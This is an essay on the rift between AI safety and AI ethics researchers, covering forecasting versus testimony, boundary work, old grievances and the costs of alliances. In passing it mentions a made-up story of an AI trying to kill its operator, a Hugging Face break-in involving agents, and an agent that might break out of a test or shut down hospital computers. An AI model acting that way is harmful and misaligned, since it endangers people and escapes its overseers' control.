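People in AI safety often reason from forecasts and thought experiments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the safety papers in their collection tried to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives. People in AI ethics rely more on documented cases, history and the testimony of those affected. They accuse the safety side of giving probabilities for catastrophes without evidence, drawing faulty analogies with nuclear weapons and, in one case, making up a story about an AI that tried to kill its operator.

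The last example shows why the difference causes so much suspicion. Even though the story never happened, it could be useful as a thought experiment about what a system with a certain goal would have reason to do. But it would be false as a report, and a reader who is used to case studies will feel cheated when she discovers that nobody ran the test.

The two groups also differ on what makes a judgement trustworthy. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked the 17 participants to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions. This is a sensible way to stop them from repeating the views of the most famous participant. But an ethics researcher who relied on her own model of other people's lives would make the mistake that participatory methods are meant to prevent.

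Victims' testimony and forecasts can't replace each other, since future victims can't testify and we can't learn from a forecast what it is like to fight a false accusation of fraud. The break-in at Hugging Face was unusual because it gave both groups new evidence, with a real victim and records of what the agents did for investigators, and a reason for forecasters to revise their estimates.

Agreement on facts would help here, but people first have to accept them as facts. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. Neither group moved much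 towards the other during the project, and even the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The sceptics were mainly people with good forecasting records, not AI ethics researchers, and everyone involved was willing to estimate the probability of extinction, which many people in AI ethics would refuse to do. The method is still worth copying for narrower disputes, such as whether a particular safeguard will fail within a year, where both sides might accept the same test.

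*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers. They would have to document their work, let others verify it, and publish the materials behind it instead of relying on informal forum posts. An ethics researcher could then check a claim without knowing anyone in the community. She might still think the forecast built on it is worthless, but she could at least see where she and its author disagree.

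### Who counts as an expert

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for efforts to decide who belongs to a field and who has authority in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the term to quarrels over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues give status and which problems deserve funding.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation made the news, Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, the press readily believed people from the industry, whether they promoted AI or feared it, and either ignored critics or put them in the "sceptics box". In this account, the press treated Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, as qualified to speak about the fate of humanity because he had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, while people who had studied the effects of AI for years appeared, if at all, as the opposing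 view.

Bender has a good case about Coxon, but critics do boundary work too. When Hendrix asked what could replace the TESCREAL vision of the future, Metcalf answered that that vision is so wrong that "it's not even worth saying it's wrong". Jenna Burrell said in the same conversation that she didn't want to debate on those terms. She may be right to refuse, since accepting a question often means accepting its assumptions. But to someone in AI safety, she seems to have ruled the subject out without an argument.

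People in AI safety also draw boundaries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention the label "AI capability deniers" and the habit of dismissing ethics problems as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. In a 2023 discussion among effective altruists, one participant said that some philosophers in AI ethics probably couldn't write a beginner's program. Programming ability has little bearing on whether a welfare office should be allowed to use a fraud detector. The same participant had more respect for the fiercest critics of effective altruism, because they knew more about the technology, and thought they would be better partners.

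Much of the dispute would go away if people said which question they wanted an expert to answer. A security engineer can best judge whether an agent could break out of a test. A hospital manager knows more about what would happen if the agent shut down the computers on a ward. Neither has any special authority on whether the public should accept the risk. Agreement on the facts would settle some claims to expertise on the engineering question, but hardly any on whether to accept the risk.

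In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to define away the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. They consider a simple account on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That would include most work on bias and privacy. They argue that this is the concept we ought to have, even though safety researchers often talk as if their field were only about future catastrophes. Their proposal would make it harder to dismiss an audit of hiring software as "not real safety". But ethics researchers might not welcome it, because a funder could put all its money into catastrophic risk and still report that it supports the whole field.

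### Old injuries

Many people in AI ethics think people in AI safety have treated them badly. Bristow and colleagues list complaints that safety people played down their subject, ignored their expertise, called their concerns "pet issues" or mere arguments about status, and gloated when the press began covering extinction risk. Lack of credit is another source of resentment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the fields ignore each other, one can "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them.

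People in AI safety remember being mocked. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* quotes a description of a taboo under which anyone who raised the danger would be "treated like a crazy person" and might find it harder to get a job. Critics have called AI safety work a fetish, a pseudo-religion and a set of "wishful worries". Some also say that concern about AI is rooted in eugenics. A researcher who joined the field because she was frightened for her children will take that as an attack on her character, whatever its merits as intellectual history.

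In the same 2023 discussion, one effective altruist wrote that some prominent critics "genuinely believe we are all literal fascists". Another said he had only ever seen hostility from ethics towards safety, though he granted that his sample was biased. He was partly right about the published record, since most of the openly confrontational papers come from the ethics side. But a third participant pointed out that ethics people were using words to respond to what safety researchers had done. In their view, safety researchers mixed with the big laboratories for years, helped to make "AGI" a respectable goal and had far more influence over what companies built, then were hurt when critics were rude about it. People will therefore disagree about who started the conflict, depending on whether they judge by insults or by power.

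These comments show how a few people explained the quarrel to each other, but not how many others agree. There is some sign that the fear is real, though. Bristow and colleagues, whose paper argues for cooperation, withheld seven references and thanked none of their advisers by name, citing the sensitivity of the topic.

People would still remember past insults even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction. An honest account might help with grievances that depend on facts, such as who said what or why someone lost a job. For other grievances, an apology would probably help more than another study.

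### What an alliance costs a leader

The head of an organisation has to consider her supporters' grievances as well as her own. If her members believe that the other side is racist, or that it laughs at people who are trying to prevent a catastrophe, they will see a joint press conference as a betrayal.

Suppose ten groups are considering a joint letter, and each signature raises the chance of a good law by one percentage point. One director expects to lose a tenth of her donors if she signs. She bears that loss alone and at once, while everybody shares the benefit of a law that may never pass. She may hope that the letter succeeds and still not sign it. Other directors in her position will do the same, so the letter goes out with only three signatures.

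An ethics campaigner who works with safety groups also has to answer for their supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how PauseAI had to condemn a violent attack, which the article links to the same "doomer" ideas that had inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. An ethics group that had just campaigned with PauseAI would also have faced reporters' questions about the attack, although neither organisation was involved.

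Leaders may overestimate the opposition among their own members. In a group of 100, perhaps 60 would accept an alliance, 25 wouldn't mind and 15 would hate it. If only the 15 speak up, the director hears only anger, and each of the 60 concludes that she is alone. Bristow and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance. An anonymous poll would be a cheap way to find out what members think, though it might show that the leaders' fear was justified.

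They recommend that people act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. A critic in AI ethics might acknowledge that not all the recent excitement about AI is snake oil. Someone in AI safety might criticise colleagues who belittle harm from biased software. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics particularly want people in AI safety to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. A safety leader who believes this could say so without changing her forecast of the risk. Her critics might believe her because saying it would annoy some of her colleagues.

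At Cambridge, Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk, and Kerry McInerney, who studies AI from a feminist perspective, began a joint project on the global politics of AI. Some effective altruists who welcomed the project had given up on winning over the harshest critics. One of them said the most committed safety people were just as unlikely to stop seeing work on bias as a waste of time. He thought a core of cooperative work would make a difference even if neither group ever changed its mind.
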